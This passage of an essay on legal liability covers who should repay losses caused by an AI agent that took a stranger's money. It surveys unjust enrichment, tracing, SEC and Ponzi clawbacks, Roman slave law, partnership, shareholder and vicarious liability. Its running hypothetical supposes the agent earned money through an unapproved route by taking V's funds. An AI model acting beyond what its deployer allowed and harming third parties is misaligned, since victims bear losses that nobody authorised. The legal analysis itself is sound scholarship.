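Another argument appeals to fairness to the beneficiaries. García-Portela suggests that the unfairness lies in charging people who had no way of knowing that they might have to pay, rather than in charging them for damage they could not have foreseen, because they have made plans that depend on the money. The law often makes people pay for unforeseeable damage without much protest. For example, a chemical company may have to pay for polluting a river even if it took every reasonable precaution, but it knew the rule beforehand and could have stayed out of the business.

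If that is why we should not surprise innocent polluters with a bill, we should hesitate to surprise innocent beneficiaries too. García-Portela concludes only that charging beneficiaries instead of polluters may not escape the objection, not that beneficiaries should never pay. People can plan around an insurance premium or a tax that the government announces in advance, but not around the discovery that last year's income came from a stranger's account.

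This is a strong case for not making B pay, since B may have hired staff and bought stock to serve the extra customers. It is also a good reason for insurance to cover V's $30,000 of lost trade, since no one is holding that money.

The objection is less convincing in A's case. García-Portela accepts that it depends on how long people have relied on a benefit before discovering its source. A still has $40,000 of V's money in the bank, and giving it back would disrupt very little.

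The boat example also shows that the misfortune view leaves out ownership. If a storm carries your boat into Ines's garden, you have been unlucky, but the boat is still yours, and nobody would suggest that public insurance should buy you another while Ines keeps the first one. If an insurer did replace it, the insurer would presumably want the old boat from Ines. Insurance is a good way to share losses that nobody can recover, but here you can get the boat back.

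A's holiday is harder to classify. The $20,000 was V's money, just as the boat was yours, but A has spent it and can't return the holiday. If A has to find another $20,000, A bears a loss that was nobody's fault; otherwise V bears it.

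## When must innocent recipients give back wrongful gains in law?

In the English case *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991), decided by the House of Lords, Lord Templeman imagined a thief who gives £20,000 of stolen money to an innocent friend. He thought the friend would owe the victim nothing if they had spent it on a trip round the world that they would not otherwise have taken, but would have to pay it back if it was still in the bank.

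The friend is equally innocent in both versions, so the outcome depends on how much of the gain is left. The law of unjust enrichment has a fairly settled way of working that out.

### The four questions in a claim

According to Burrows (2014), in *Inner Temple Lecture on Unjust Enrichment*, an English court asks four questions:

1. Did the defendant gain something?
2. Did the gain come at the claimant's expense?
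3. Was it unjust?
4. Does the defendant have a defence?

"Unjust" has a narrow meaning here. The claimant must point to a recognised defect in how the defendant came by the gain, rather than simply argue that the result is unfair. Lawyers call such a defect an "unjust factor", and examples include mistake and duress.

The simplest case is a mistaken payment, such as the rent sent to a mistyped account number. The stranger gained the money, it came from you, and you would not have paid it but for your mistake. You can recover it even if the stranger neither knew about the mistake nor caused it. Burrows adds that your carelessness is irrelevant unless you deliberately took a risk. In a negligence case, a jury might reduce V's compensation because V was lax about security, but that would not count against V in a claim of this kind.

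The sums can be large. In *Derby v. Scottish Equitable Plc* (2001), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a man whom a judge had ordered to repay just over £162,000 that a company had paid him by mistake.

You can't recover a mistaken payment if you owed the recipient the money anyway. German law makes this idea central to restitution. Under the German Civil Code, as Kiefel explains in *Lessons from a “conversation” about restitution*, anyone who obtains something at another person's expense "without legal ground" must give it up. It is enough that the recipient had no right to the gain, for example under a valid contract, so the claimant does not have to identify a mistake or other defect.

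The German rule suits V better. V did not pay A by mistake, because V never decided to pay anybody. In English law, V would do better to rely on theft cases, in which the owner also made no decision. However, V's agent may not have been capable of stealing.

### Stolen money in a casino

*Lipkin Gorman* is the leading English case on stolen money. Cass, a partner in a firm of solicitors, took money from the firm's bank account and gambled it at the Playboy Club in London, which did not know he was stealing. Over several months he staked £561,014 and won £378,294. The two sides agreed that, after adjustments, the club's net gain was £174,745. Cass had at most £20,050 of his own to lose, so at least £154,695 of that gain must have been the firm's money. The House of Lords ordered the club to pay the firm that amount.

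The club argued that it had given Cass something in return for the money: gambling chips and a chance of winning. Someone who honestly gives value for stolen money can normally keep it. If Cass had spent £20,000 of the firm's money on a car worth £20,000, the firm could not have recovered it from the dealer. But an 1845 statute made gambling contracts void. The judges therefore saw the club as closer to the thief's friend than to the car dealer, because its promise to pay Cass's winnings had no legal force and the chips were just a convenient way of keeping track of his money.

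One reason to treat the dealer differently is that shops could hardly operate if they had to investigate where each customer's money came from. The protection is weaker for goods, and in English law someone who honestly buys a stolen car usually has to return it to the owner.

C is in the car dealer's position, because it gave full value for V's money. A court wouldn't normally ask whether C made a profit on the sale, because a buyer in good faith doesn't have to show that the exchange was equal. So we don't need to decide whether to compare C's position with a month when its machines stood idle. C would lose this protection if it had known that the agent was paying with someone else's money.

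A gave nothing in return when the $60,000 arrived, so A looks more like the friend. A might reply that the payment honoured an existing claim to the agent's earnings. That could be a good reply if a contract entitled A to the money, but it is weak if A had a right only to what the agent had properly earned, because V's money was not earnings.

### When the recipient has spent the money

In *Lipkin Gorman*, the House of Lords also expressly accepted the defence of change of position for the first time. Lord Goff, who gave the main judgment on this point, reasoned that making an innocent person repay money that is gone may be a greater injustice than leaving the victim without it. For example, if a thief gives your money to someone who honestly passes it on to charity, you cannot recover it from that person.

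Spending the money is not enough to establish the defence. If the recipient used it for rent or groceries they would have paid for anyway, they have saved the same amount of their own money and are still better off. The defence also doesn't protect someone who spends the money after learning the facts. The table applies these rules to A, who received $60,000, and assumes that the other $40,000 stays in the bank.

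| What A innocently did with the remaining $20,000 | What A would owe V |
|---|---|
| Took a holiday that A would have taken anyway | $60,000 |
| Bought a car that A would not otherwise have bought, now worth $12,000 | $52,000 |
| Took a holiday that A would not otherwise have taken | $40,000 |

The result in the last row seems to reward extravagance. A cautious person who pays the mortgage with V's money owes all of it, while A owes nothing for the holiday. Barry and Wiens would charge A what the holiday was worth to A. The legal rule spares judges from pricing A's enjoyment, and it never makes A sell something to pay for a trip that A would have refused at full price. But V bears the $20,000 loss, and Goff's remark about the greater injustice does not explain why the balance should favour A.

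The defence was harder to apply to the casino. The club had changed its position by paying Cass when he won, but if each bet were a separate transaction, the firm could have claimed every losing stake in full, regardless of what the club had paid out on other bets. Goff thought it was fairer to take the bets together, though he admitted that this "may not be entirely logical; but it is surely just". The club had risked losing each time Cass placed a bet, and by the laws of chance, taking that risk repeatedly meant that he would sometimes win.

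German law is more generous to recipients. They owe only what remains of the enrichment when the claimant asks for it back, provided they did not know that it had no legal ground. They don't have to show that they relied on the money or looked after it sensibly. Kiefel reports that the defence covers bad investments and even theft. If a pickpocket had taken $20,000 of V's money from A, A would owe nothing for that sum. As in England, the defence doesn't cover ordinary living expenses. Kiefel thinks the broad defence offsets the breadth of the claim itself, since German claimants need to prove less but may also recover less.

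Australian judges have objected to treating the defence as a matter of arithmetic. In *Change of Position in the High Court*, Bant describes a case in which a fraudster persuaded a finance company to pay two suppliers for equipment that did not exist. He told the suppliers that the payments were settling his companies' debts, so they stopped chasing the debts, and one agreed to set aside court judgments it had already won. By the time the finance company discovered the fraud, nobody could say how much the suppliers would have recovered if they had kept trying. In 2014 the High Court of Australia let both keep the money, holding that it was enough that they had lost something substantial and could not get it back.

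This could matter to people who receive money from AI agents. If A had turned down a job because the agent's payments seemed reliable, A would find it hard to prove exactly how much money A had lost as a result. An English court that calculated strictly might ignore the loss, but an Australian court might take it into account.

A recipient who acted in good faith and spent the money usefully may still have to repay it. In the High Court of Australia case *Redland City Council v Kozik* (2024), a council had charged waterfront landowners for cleaning and repairing canals. After doing the work, it discovered that its own procedural error had made the charges invalid. The work had raised the value of the land by far more than each owner had paid. The council refunded what it had not spent and argued that it should keep the rest, but it lost.

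### When the money passes through other hands

V's money went to A through the agent. This may be a problem for V, because an unjust enrichment claim usually requires a direct transfer from the claimant to the defendant.

The main English case is the UK Supreme Court's *The Commissioners for Her Majesty’s Revenue and Customs v Investment Trust Companies* (2017). Some investment trusts had paid value-added tax on their managers' services, and later learned that no tax was due. For every £100 the trusts paid, the managers kept £25 to cover tax on their own purchases and sent £75 to the tax authorities. The managers could recover only part of the money for the trusts, so the trusts sued the tax authorities directly.

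The trusts lost because the authorities had gained only the £75, and had not gained even that at the trusts' expense in the legal sense. The trusts had paid their managers, and the managers had separately paid their own tax bill. The UK Supreme Court accepted that some payments that look indirect count as direct, as when an agent in the ordinary legal sense passes money on, or when several coordinated steps amount to a single transaction. It did not rule out further exceptions. Day points out in *"At the Expense of" in Unjust Enrichment* that the judgment leaves some uncertainty about what "direct" means.

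The barrister Thomas Lowe concludes that if somebody pays a company by mistake, and the company pays a dividend to its shareholders, the payer generally can't use unjust enrichment to recover the dividend from them. That would worry V, because A's share of the agent's earnings resembles a dividend. V could answer that a shareholder is protected because the company is a separate legal person, whereas an AI agent is not, so the money passed from V to A without going through anyone else. That is a reasonable argument, but the company that operated the agent may have owned the wallet when the money arrived, in which case the money went through that company first.

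V's safer option is tracing. Suppose a thief steals your laptop, sells it for £600, buys a bicycle with the cash and gives it to his sister. Tracing lets you show that the bicycle represents your laptop. You may then be able to claim the bicycle from the sister, even though you have never dealt with her. Lowe regards this as a matter of property law and doubts that unjust enrichment is needed to explain it.

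Tracing can also put V ahead of A's other creditors. An ordinary unjust enrichment claim is for a sum of money, and if A is bankrupt, V may receive only a fraction of it. Burrows explains that a claim to a particular asset has priority. If V could show that the $40,000 in A's bank account was V's money, V might recover all of it while A's credit card company received very little.

Tracing depends on records, so an agent that mixes money from many sources in one wallet could make it difficult to establish whose money went where. Tracing also fails when nothing is left to find. V could trace the $20,000 only as far as the travel agent, who gave value for it.

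English courts apply a stricter test before holding someone personally liable for trust property they no longer have. Suppose a trustee wrongly pays £50,000 from a pension fund to his niece. While she has the money, the fund can claim it from her even if she is innocent. If she has spent it, the fund can usually make her repay it only if she knew enough about its source that keeping the benefit would be unconscionable. Lawyers call this claim "knowing receipt".

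The solicitors did not have to prove that the Playboy Club knew anything, so it seems odd that the pension fund has to prove knowledge against the niece. Protecting her from having to pay out of her own savings may not justify the stricter test, because the change of position defence could already do that if she had spent the money on something unusual. Webb (2007), in *Property, Unjust Enrichment and Restitution*, argues that the law's varied responses to misapplied assets are unprincipled, because the owner's complaint is always that the asset was theirs and they did not agree to part with it.

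If a court held that the agent's wallet contained trust money, A's innocence would be a second reason not to charge A for the holiday, but the $40,000 would still belong to V.

### Two American rules for people accused of nothing

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, can pursue innocent people, called "relief defendants", who hold the proceeds of someone else's fraud. Under the usual test, from the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Thomas Edward Cavanagh* (1998), a court may make an order against someone not accused of wrongdoing who received ill-gotten funds and has no legitimate claim to them.

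Cavanagh was an investment banker accused of driving up the price of a company's shares. He gave some of the shares to a business associate, who had them put in an account belonging to his own wife, Tamar Lehmann. Lehmann testified that she had not known about the shares, their sale or the $500,000 that ended up in her bank account. The court upheld an order freezing the money. It thought the SEC was likely to show that the shares were a gift, but it had not yet decided that she must give up the money. If she could keep such a gift, any fraudster could protect the proceeds by giving them to relatives who knew nothing about it.

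The SEC still has to connect each relief defendant to the proceeds. In a later case about an asset freeze, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found enough evidence of ill-gotten gains for only nine of sixteen relief defendants.

Courts have since had to decide what makes a claim legitimate. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Haydée Yolanda Sanchez-Diaz Monge* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit considered the case of a woman whose former husband had bought her a BMW with money from an alleged fraud. The alleged fraud began years after their divorce, and nobody suggested that she knew about it. A lower court had ordered her to pay $169,804, the price of the car plus $35,304 in interest.

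The US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit reversed the order. The car was part of an agreement under which she took over full-time care of the couple's son, and the court counted this as giving value. What she gave had to be more than nominal, but it did not have to match the price of the car. The court also mentioned employees who keep their wages and people who give up a legal claim for payment.

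C would easily pass this test, as it would in England. A's position again depends on what A was entitled to under its claim to the earnings and what A gave for that claim. The First Circuit cited an earlier decision protecting creditors who, before the SEC acted, had signed an agreement giving them rights to the funds. If A received the claim as a gift, A looks more like Lehmann.

V could not bring such a case. The SEC brings these cases, and only for breaches of securities law, but its powers have recently become easier to use. After Ongkaruck Sripetch pleaded guilty to selling unregistered securities in a penny-stock scheme, a court ordered him to repay more than $3 million. He objected that the SEC had not proved that any investor lost money, as Sherman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court upholds broad reading of SEC authority to recoup ill-gotten gains*. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court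 unanimously ruled that the SEC did not have to prove such a loss.

The SEC's disgorgement orders totaled more than $6 billion in fiscal 2024 and almost $11 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Bolsters SEC’s Power to Recoup Illegal Gains* (2026).

Sripetch was a wrongdoer, so the ruling does not enlarge the class of innocent people who have to pay. It does make the contrast with English unjust enrichment clearer, because an English claimant must have lost something by providing the benefit, while the SEC can take a gain even if nobody can be shown to have lost anything. According to Law360's *Justices Asked To Again Tackle SEC Disgorgement*, a Florida brokerage has since asked the Supreme Court to consider a question about identifying victims, which the brokerage says the June ruling left open.

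The second American rule concerns Ponzi schemes, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with money from later ones. When a scheme collapses, some investors have taken out more than they put in, often without suspecting the fraud. A court-appointed trustee or receiver can generally recover the difference and share it among those who lost money.

The trustee for Bernard Madoff's firm used this approach after the firm collapsed in 2008. Many customers had account statements showing years of steady profits from trades that had never taken place. The trustee disregarded the statements and compared what each customer had paid in with what they had taken out. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

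| | Paid in | Withdrew | Last statement showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First customer | $100,000 | $160,000 | $90,000 | Has $60,000 of other people's money |
| Second customer | $100,000 | $0 | $250,000 | Has lost $100,000 |

The $60,000 that the trustee is demanding from the first customer came from people like the second customer, though the first may sincerely believe that it is honest profit and that the trustee is ignoring another $90,000. An innocent investor can normally keep withdrawals up to the amount they invested, because they gave value for that amount, but a fraudster's invented profits don't count as value.

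This is harsher than the English rule about the friend's trip round the world. Having already spent the $60,000 is not usually a defence by itself, although time limits protect older withdrawals. One justification is that the customers are all innocent investors in the same scheme. If the first customer keeps the $60,000, the second bears a larger share of a loss that neither caused.

As in this case, A received a stranger's money and thought it was a return. The main difference is that V never invested in anything or chose to take part, which seems to make V's claim stronger than the second customer's.

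### Advantages that nobody transferred

None of these rules helps V against B. The Supreme Court said in the *Investment Trust Companies* case that an incidental benefit is not a transfer of value. Judges had been saying similar things for over a century. Lowe cites Lord Halsbury's example of a man who improves his neighbour's view by cutting down his own trees. Halsbury thought it would be absurd if the neighbour had to pay.

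*Edinburgh and District Tramways Co Ltd v Courtenay*, a 1908 Scottish case, shows how the rule works in business. An advertising firm rented space on the outside of trams and had to supply the boards for its advertisements. The tram company then introduced trams that already had suitable boards. This saved the firm money, and the tram company asked to be paid for it. The court refused because providing the benefit had cost the tram company nothing extra. *Incidental Benefits* (2013) quotes the judge's comparison with a man who heats his house and sends part of his coal bill to the neighbour he has warmed.

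V could fairly object that these examples are too easy, because the man with the trees wanted them gone and the tram company wanted new trams. V did not want to close. The closure cost V $30,000, and B gained because of it.

V cannot show that B's gain was transferred from V. The extra $25,000 belonged to the customers until they chose to spend it, and B gave them goods in exchange. V had no right to their business. German law has a broader formula but would probably lead to the same result, because each sale gave B a legal ground for keeping the money.

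Judges are reluctant to go further partly because they want the law to be certain. Before 2017, some English courts had asked only whether there was a sufficient link between one person's loss and another's gain, which left it unclear what counted as sufficient. Lowe welcomes the return to a firmer rule. Courts would struggle to handle claims against every competitor that profited from a closure, strike or fire. That is a good reason for judges not to make B pay, but it doesn't prove that B has no moral duty to V.

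The position would change if twenty customers had already paid V for their orders and the agent had sent those payments to B. V could then trace the money and claim it back, unless B had innocently given something in exchange for it. But V cannot recover the price of goods that V never sold.

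## When does sharing in an activity's profits make a person liable for its losses?

The law of unjust enrichment requires A to give up only what A gained, so if A hands over the $40,000 in the bank, V is still $90,000 short. Other rules can make people pay more than they gained. A partner can lose a house over the debts of a business that never made a profit, and a haulage company may have to pay for a driver's crash even if the trip earned it nothing. If A's claim to the agent's earnings put A in the position of a partner or an employer, A could owe V the whole $130,000.

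### Roman masters and their slaves

Roman slaves ran shops, ships and estates, but the law treated them as property, so nobody could sue them. At first, a slave's contracts didn't bind the master either. *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (Heine and Quintavalla, 2023) explains that masters could therefore keep the benefits of a slave's business without answering for its debts, which made traders reluctant to deal with slaves. The praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, gradually gave traders ways to sue the master.

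The jurist Gaius set out how much a master owed in his *Fourth Commentary*, in the second century AD. Masters often set aside a fund, called a *peculium*, for a slave to manage. Suppose a slave borrows 100 coins, spends 20 on urgent repairs to the master's roof and loses the other 80 in a bad deal. With these invented figures, Gaius's rules give the following results:

| The master's involvement | What the master owes the lender |
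|---|---|
| Ordered the loan | 100 |
| Gave no order, but had set aside a fund that now contains 30 | 50 (20 for the roof and 30 from the fund) |
| Gave no order and set aside no fund | 20 |

A master who ordered the loan owed all of it because the lender had relied on the master's credit. A master who put a slave in charge of a shop or ship also owed the whole of any debt the slave took on for that business. Gaius defines a ship's operator as the person who receives its daily returns, and a 2020 European Parliament proposal similarly defined an AI system's operator partly as someone who benefits from it. But the Roman operator had also chosen who was in charge of the ship.

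In the last row, the master owes 20 coins only because the roof is his. The jurist Ulpian applied the same idea to theft in a passage from *The Digest or Pandects* (trans. Scott, 1932). If a slave stole something and the master ended up richer, the victim could claim the amount of the master's gain. Ulpian cites an earlier jurist, Labeo, who thought it most unjust for a master to profit from a slave's theft without accounting for it. This is close to V's complaint against A.

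The Romans could be stricter than modern courts about benefits that had disappeared. If a slave bought grain on credit to feed the household and it rotted in the granary, the master still had to pay. They were more lenient about luxuries. If a slave borrowed money to decorate the house with stucco, the master did not have to pay for decoration he would never have ordered, but he had to let the lender remove it if that would not damage the house. If the master had agreed to the luxury, he had to pay for it. A chose to go on holiday, so a Roman judge might have been less sympathetic to A than an English one.

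When a slave injured someone or stole from them, the master could either pay the damages or surrender the slave to the victim. Gaius thought it would be unjust for a slave's misconduct to cost the master more than the loss of the slave. The claim followed the slave, so a buyer might have to pay for a theft committed before the sale. Owners of animals had a similar choice. In Scott's translation, the victim's claim ended if the animal died before the case reached a certain stage.

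### Applying the Roman rules to software

The lawyer Andrew Katz proposed a modern *peculium* in SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008). The owner of a software agent could register it and set aside a fund backed by an insurer or bank. Anyone dealing with the agent could look up how much of the fund was still available. The owner would owe no more than the fund, except in cases such as fraud or dangerous goods. Owners who did not register would probably be strictly liable for whatever their agents did. Leibo and colleagues suggest a similar "digital peculium" of registered capital or insurance.

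An insured fund would avoid a weakness of the Roman *peculium*, which the master legally owned. Katz asks what would have stopped him from emptying it before a creditor won in court. The wallet of the agent that harmed V had the same weakness, and it was emptied.

Even a secure fund protects lenders better than it protects V. A lender can check the fund's size and refuse to deal with the agent. V has no such choice, so the fund would have to be large enough to cover harm to strangers. The Roman rule for strangers was surrender of the slave, which Katz calls a blunt instrument because the slave's value had nothing to do with the amount of harm. Surrender would work even less well for software, since an owner could hand over the agent and keep a copy.

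Heine and Quintavalla focus more on the rule about the master's enrichment. They suggest that when a person and an AI system work so closely together that nobody can tell which broke a contract, the system's owner should pay if the owner benefited. The owner could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. They would apply the same idea to airline booking systems that learn to fix prices together. Passengers could identify the owners who gained from the higher prices, even if no human had agreed to the scheme.

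This use of benefit is clever because tracing the profits can identify people whom an investigation of the software might never find. But these people also own the systems and can switch them off. Heine and Quintavalla do not extend the rule to a competing airline that sold more seats because its rivals had become expensive.

The comparison with slavery has other problems. Heine and Quintavalla acknowledge that slaves were thinking, feeling human beings who could do far more than an AI system can alone. Pagallo, who has also written about the comparison, warns that Roman law was much more complex than robotics experts usually suggest. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that legislators could already create companies for AI systems, and doubts that long-abandoned slave laws are a good argument for doing so.

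V's main difficulty is that every Roman remedy requires a master. A receives the agent's earnings, as a master would, but never gave the agent a fund, put it in charge of anything or had the power to stop it.

### When profits made someone a partner

English law once had a rule that would have made A liable. In *Waugh v Carver* (1793), two ship agencies in different ports had agreed to share certain profits but bear their own losses. The court held that they were liable to outsiders as if they were partners, although they were not partners between themselves.

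The reason came from an earlier case, *Grace v Smith*, in which the judge said that anyone who takes a share of the profits "takes a part of the fund which the creditor relies on for payment". Chest of Books' *How A Partnership May Be Formed Part 2* explains that the rule applied even if the person had never claimed to be a partner and the creditor had never heard of them.

The argument for making profit-sharers liable is weaker than it sounds. A business has a profit only after allowing for what it owes, so taking a share of the true profits leaves its creditors no worse off. A fixed rent or salary can hurt them more, because the business has to pay it even in a bad year. Yet the old rule made the profit-sharer liable but not the landlord.

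In *Cox v Hickman* (1860), the House of Lords abandoned the rule. Two ironmasters called Smith, who were in financial trouble, transferred their business to trustees, who were to run it and repay the creditors out of the profits (Khan, *Case Study*). An unpaid supplier then sued two of the old creditors, arguing that sharing the profits made them partners.

If the supplier had been right, creditors who had waited to be repaid would have become liable for what the business owed to others. The Lords rejected the claim. Lord Cranworth explained that a person is liable for a business's debts because others are running it on that person's behalf. A right to the profits is often good evidence of this, since people usually run businesses for whoever gets the profits. But it is only evidence, and the trustees were running the ironworks to pay off the Smiths' debts.

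In the 1872 case *Mollwo, March and Company Vs The Court of Wards*, a rajah had lent a large sum to a trading firm in return for interest and a commission on its profits. He also had extensive powers to supervise its dealings. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from India, decided that he was still a lender, because his powers were meant to protect the loan. So sharing in a firm's profits and having some control over it did not always make a person liable for its losses.

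A partnership is an association of two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners, and they can form one without meaning to. Under the uniform partnership statute that most American states have adopted, a person who receives a share of a business's profits is presumed to be a partner unless the money was a payment such as wages, rent or repayment of a loan.

Who counts as a partner matters because partners can owe far more than their share. In the Court of Appeal's *Rowlands v Hodson* (2009), an agreement between two people gave one of them 1% of the profits and losses and the other 99%. An agreement like this settles how partners divide losses between themselves, but an outsider with a claim against the firm can still demand the full amount from the 1% partner.

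A would probably have been liable under the law of 1793. Under the modern American rule, V could rely on a presumption that A is a partner, but would have to identify A's partner. The AI agent could not be the partner, because it is not a legal person. The company that operated the agent might have been, but it has dissolved, and A had no say in how it ran the business.

### The investors in Lido

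A case from 2024 tested these rules on Lido, an organisation that some of its defenders said was nothing but software. Lido pools its users' Ether, a cryptocurrency, and uses it to help verify transactions, which earns rewards. The users receive 90% of the rewards, the operators who do the verifying get 5%, and Lido keeps 5%. Lido is a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. It has no directors, and people who hold its tokens vote on what it should do.

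Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of the tokens in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He argued that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities, and he wanted his money back. Lido's three founders lived abroad or could not be found, so he also sued four investment firms that had bought tokens. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided whether the case could go ahead.

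The company Dolphin argued that Lido was a set of programs that ran without human management, and that nobody can sue a program. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed. According to Samuels, Lido made decisions by voting, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. Those were the actions of "an entity run by people", and if Samuels's account was true, Lido was a general partnership.

The judge then considered each investor:

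| Investor | Tokens bought | Alleged part in running Lido | Still in the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 100 million, or 10% of the total | Guided its development | Yes |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $70 million worth | Promised to take part in governance, and gave its opinion on Lido's focus | Yes |
| Dragonfly | $25 million worth, then more | Voted to sell itself more tokens, and said it looked forward to a more active role | Yes, though the judge found it a closer call |
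| Robot Ventures | Part of a sale of 30 million | None | No |

All four stood to gain if Lido did well. The judge dismissed Robot Ventures from the case because Samuels had alleged only that it bought tokens, but allowed him to try again if he found evidence that it had been more active.

Lido had not yet distributed any profits to its token holders, and the investors argued that there could be no partnership without an agreement to share them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that, in California, sharing profits is evidence of a partnership but not a requirement. The investors could therefore be liable for all of Lido's obligations before receiving any profits. If Paradigm, one of the investors, had to pay everything, it could ask the other partners to contribute.

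At that stage the judge had to assume that Samuels's allegations were true, so the ruling did not decide that anyone was a partner. The evidence might later show that the partnership included only the founders, or everyone who held a token. The case was still going in September 2025, when the court held that the defendants had waited too long to insist on arbitration (Duane Morris, 2025).

If the ruling is a guide, A resembles Robot Ventures, because A bought or received a right to the proceeds and did nothing else. The result might be different if A had voted on how the agent should make money. Unlike Lido, V's agent has no voters, treasurer or staff. Dolphin's description, which fit Lido poorly, could be accurate for an agent that runs alone.

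### Shareholders

The investors in Lido could have avoided the problem by setting up a company. If you buy $1,000 of shares in an oil company and one of its tankers ruins a coastline, you can lose your $1,000, but the fishermen cannot claim your savings. You would also normally keep any dividends you had already received, even if they came to $5,000.

English law made limited liability generally available to companies only in 1855 and 1856. *The origins of the 1855/6 introduction of general limited liability in England* (Chaplin, 2016) notes that the reasons have puzzled historians. California made shareholders pay a proportionate part of their company's debts until 1931.

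In a 1991 article, *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed something similar for victims of corporate wrongs. They distinguished people who choose to deal with a company from people it injures. A bank that lends to a risky company can charge more interest or ask the owners for a guarantee. Someone who lives downwind of the company's factory can do neither. Limited liability therefore lets shareholders collect the profits of a dangerous business while strangers bear part of its costs, and may make such businesses look more worthwhile than they are.

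Under their proposal, if a company could not pay for the harm it had done, its shareholders would owe the shortfall in proportion to their shares. If the shortfall were $10 million, someone with 1% of the shares would owe $100,000, even if every other shareholder was penniless, whereas a partner with a 1% share in a partnership might have to pay the full $10 million. Investors wouldn't need to worry about how rich the other shareholders were, so people could still trade shares on a stock exchange.

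Shareholders might try to escape liability by selling their shares as soon as they heard about a disaster. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore generally hold liable whoever owned the shares when the managers realised that claims were very likely, or when the victims filed them, whichever came first.

Critics doubted that this would work. Joseph Grundfest argued that shares in dangerous companies would end up with investors whom courts could not easily reach, such as foreign funds, and that victims would gain little. Courts would also have to collect small sums from thousands of people.

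The proposal is still the best model for making A pay more than A gained. If A holds 60% of the rights to the agent's earnings, A's proportionate share of V's $130,000 loss would be $78,000, which is $18,000 more than A received. Unlike the old partnership rule, the proposal would not make A pay the shares of other holders who had disappeared.

But Hansmann and Kraakman argue that shareholders should pay because investors who might have to pay will demand safer companies, not because shareholders benefited. A shareholder who had never received a dividend would owe as much as one who had received large dividends. This reasoning applies to A only if people in A's position can find out how an agent behaves before they buy a claim to its earnings.

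Arbel and colleagues would start by giving the owners of their proposed A-corps limited liability, though they say they are not dogmatic about this. If it proved too generous, courts could hold owners personally liable more often, and legislators could eventually abolish the limit.

### Employers

Benefit is more prominent in arguments for vicarious liability. People often say that a company that makes money by sending vans onto the roads should also pay when its drivers hit someone.

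Ehrenzweig (1950), in *Assurance Oblige*, gives an economic version of the argument. Suppose a firm makes $50,000 from a dangerous activity that blamelessly causes $130,000 of harm. If the firm pays, it ends up $80,000 worse off than if it had never begun, whereas if the victim bears the loss, they end up $130,000 worse off. It is better for the firm to bear the loss because its profit offsets part of it.

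Taken alone, this would justify charging almost anyone who had gained, including B. But Ehrenzweig limits the argument to people who run a hazardous activity for profit and cause harm by doing so, and observes that nobody had ever suggested that the rich should bear all the accidental losses of the poor. Ehrenzweig then drops profit as the basis for liability, and proposes that people who run hazardous activities should pay for harms that they could reasonably have been expected to insure against. A delivery firm can buy such insurance, but it is hard to see what policy B could have bought against the risk that a rival would be robbed.

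In 2023, the UK Supreme Court accepted that the policy behind vicarious liability is that an organisation that takes the benefit of someone's work should bear the risk of the wrongs they commit in doing it. But benefit alone does not make the organisation liable. The wrongdoer must have been an employee, or in a relationship very like employment, and the wrong must have been closely connected with what the wrongdoer had authority to do. In the 2023 case, an elder of a Jehovah's Witness congregation had raped a woman at his home. The court found that his role was similar enough to employment, but that the rape was not closely enough connected with it, so the congregation's trustees were not liable.

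A 2020 case against Barclays Bank shows more clearly why benefit is not enough. The bank sent job applicants for compulsory medical examinations by a doctor who, they said, sexually assaulted them. Barclays used the results of the examinations, but the UK Supreme Court held that it was not liable, because the doctor was in business for himself and the bank was one of his clients. Without a limit like this, anyone who hired a plumber could be liable for the plumber's careless driving on the way to the house.

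American courts also ask how much control the employer had over the way the work was done, and whether the employee was still doing that work. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies the traditional distinction between a "detour" and a "frolic" to AI agents. An employer is still liable if a courier hits someone on a detour to get coffee, but not if the courier is on a frolic, such as driving to the seaside for the weekend. The paper suggests that if an AI agent completely abandons the plan it shared with its user, the user should stop being liable and the developer should be strictly liable for a defective design.

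The comparison is awkward because a courier on a frolic is pursuing his own interests. The agent that took V's money was still earning money, as it had been set up to do, though in a way nobody had approved. A court could call this a very bad way of doing the job or a departure from it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests asking whether the act fell within the scope the deployer had configured. This test is clearer, but it could reward deployers who write narrow instructions and do nothing to enforce them.

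Applying vicarious liability to AI systems raises two more basic difficulties. The doctrine requires another person who did the wrong, but according to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the apparent consensus is that an AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) adds that an employer may have too little control over an autonomous system for the doctrine to fit, for example when the system screens job applicants in a way that reflects neither company policy nor any employee's intention.

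Legislators could solve both problems by treating an AI agent as if it were its deployer's employee. V would then have a strong claim against the company that ran the agent, if the company still existed. A would be no more exposed to liability than before, just as an employee's brother does not have to pay for the employee's accidents even if he lives on the employee's wages.

### Knowing about the harm and profiting from it

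American trafficking law comes closer to making people pay because they benefited. Victims of forced labour and sex trafficking can sue the traffickers. Since 2008 they have also been able to sue anyone who "knowingly benefits" from participating in a venture, if that person knew or should have known that the venture was breaking the trafficking laws. The damages depend on what happened to the victim, so a hotel that charged a trafficker $80 for a room could owe hundreds of thousands of dollars.

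The benefit can be small and the knowledge indirect, so courts have had to decide what counts as participating. In 2021 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a suit by women whose traffickers had used hotels in Georgia against the hotel brands' owners, which received a percentage of room revenue. The court rejected the claims because the women had not alleged that these companies took part in a common undertaking with the traffickers. Collecting royalties was not enough, even if the companies had known that trafficking was a problem at the hotels.

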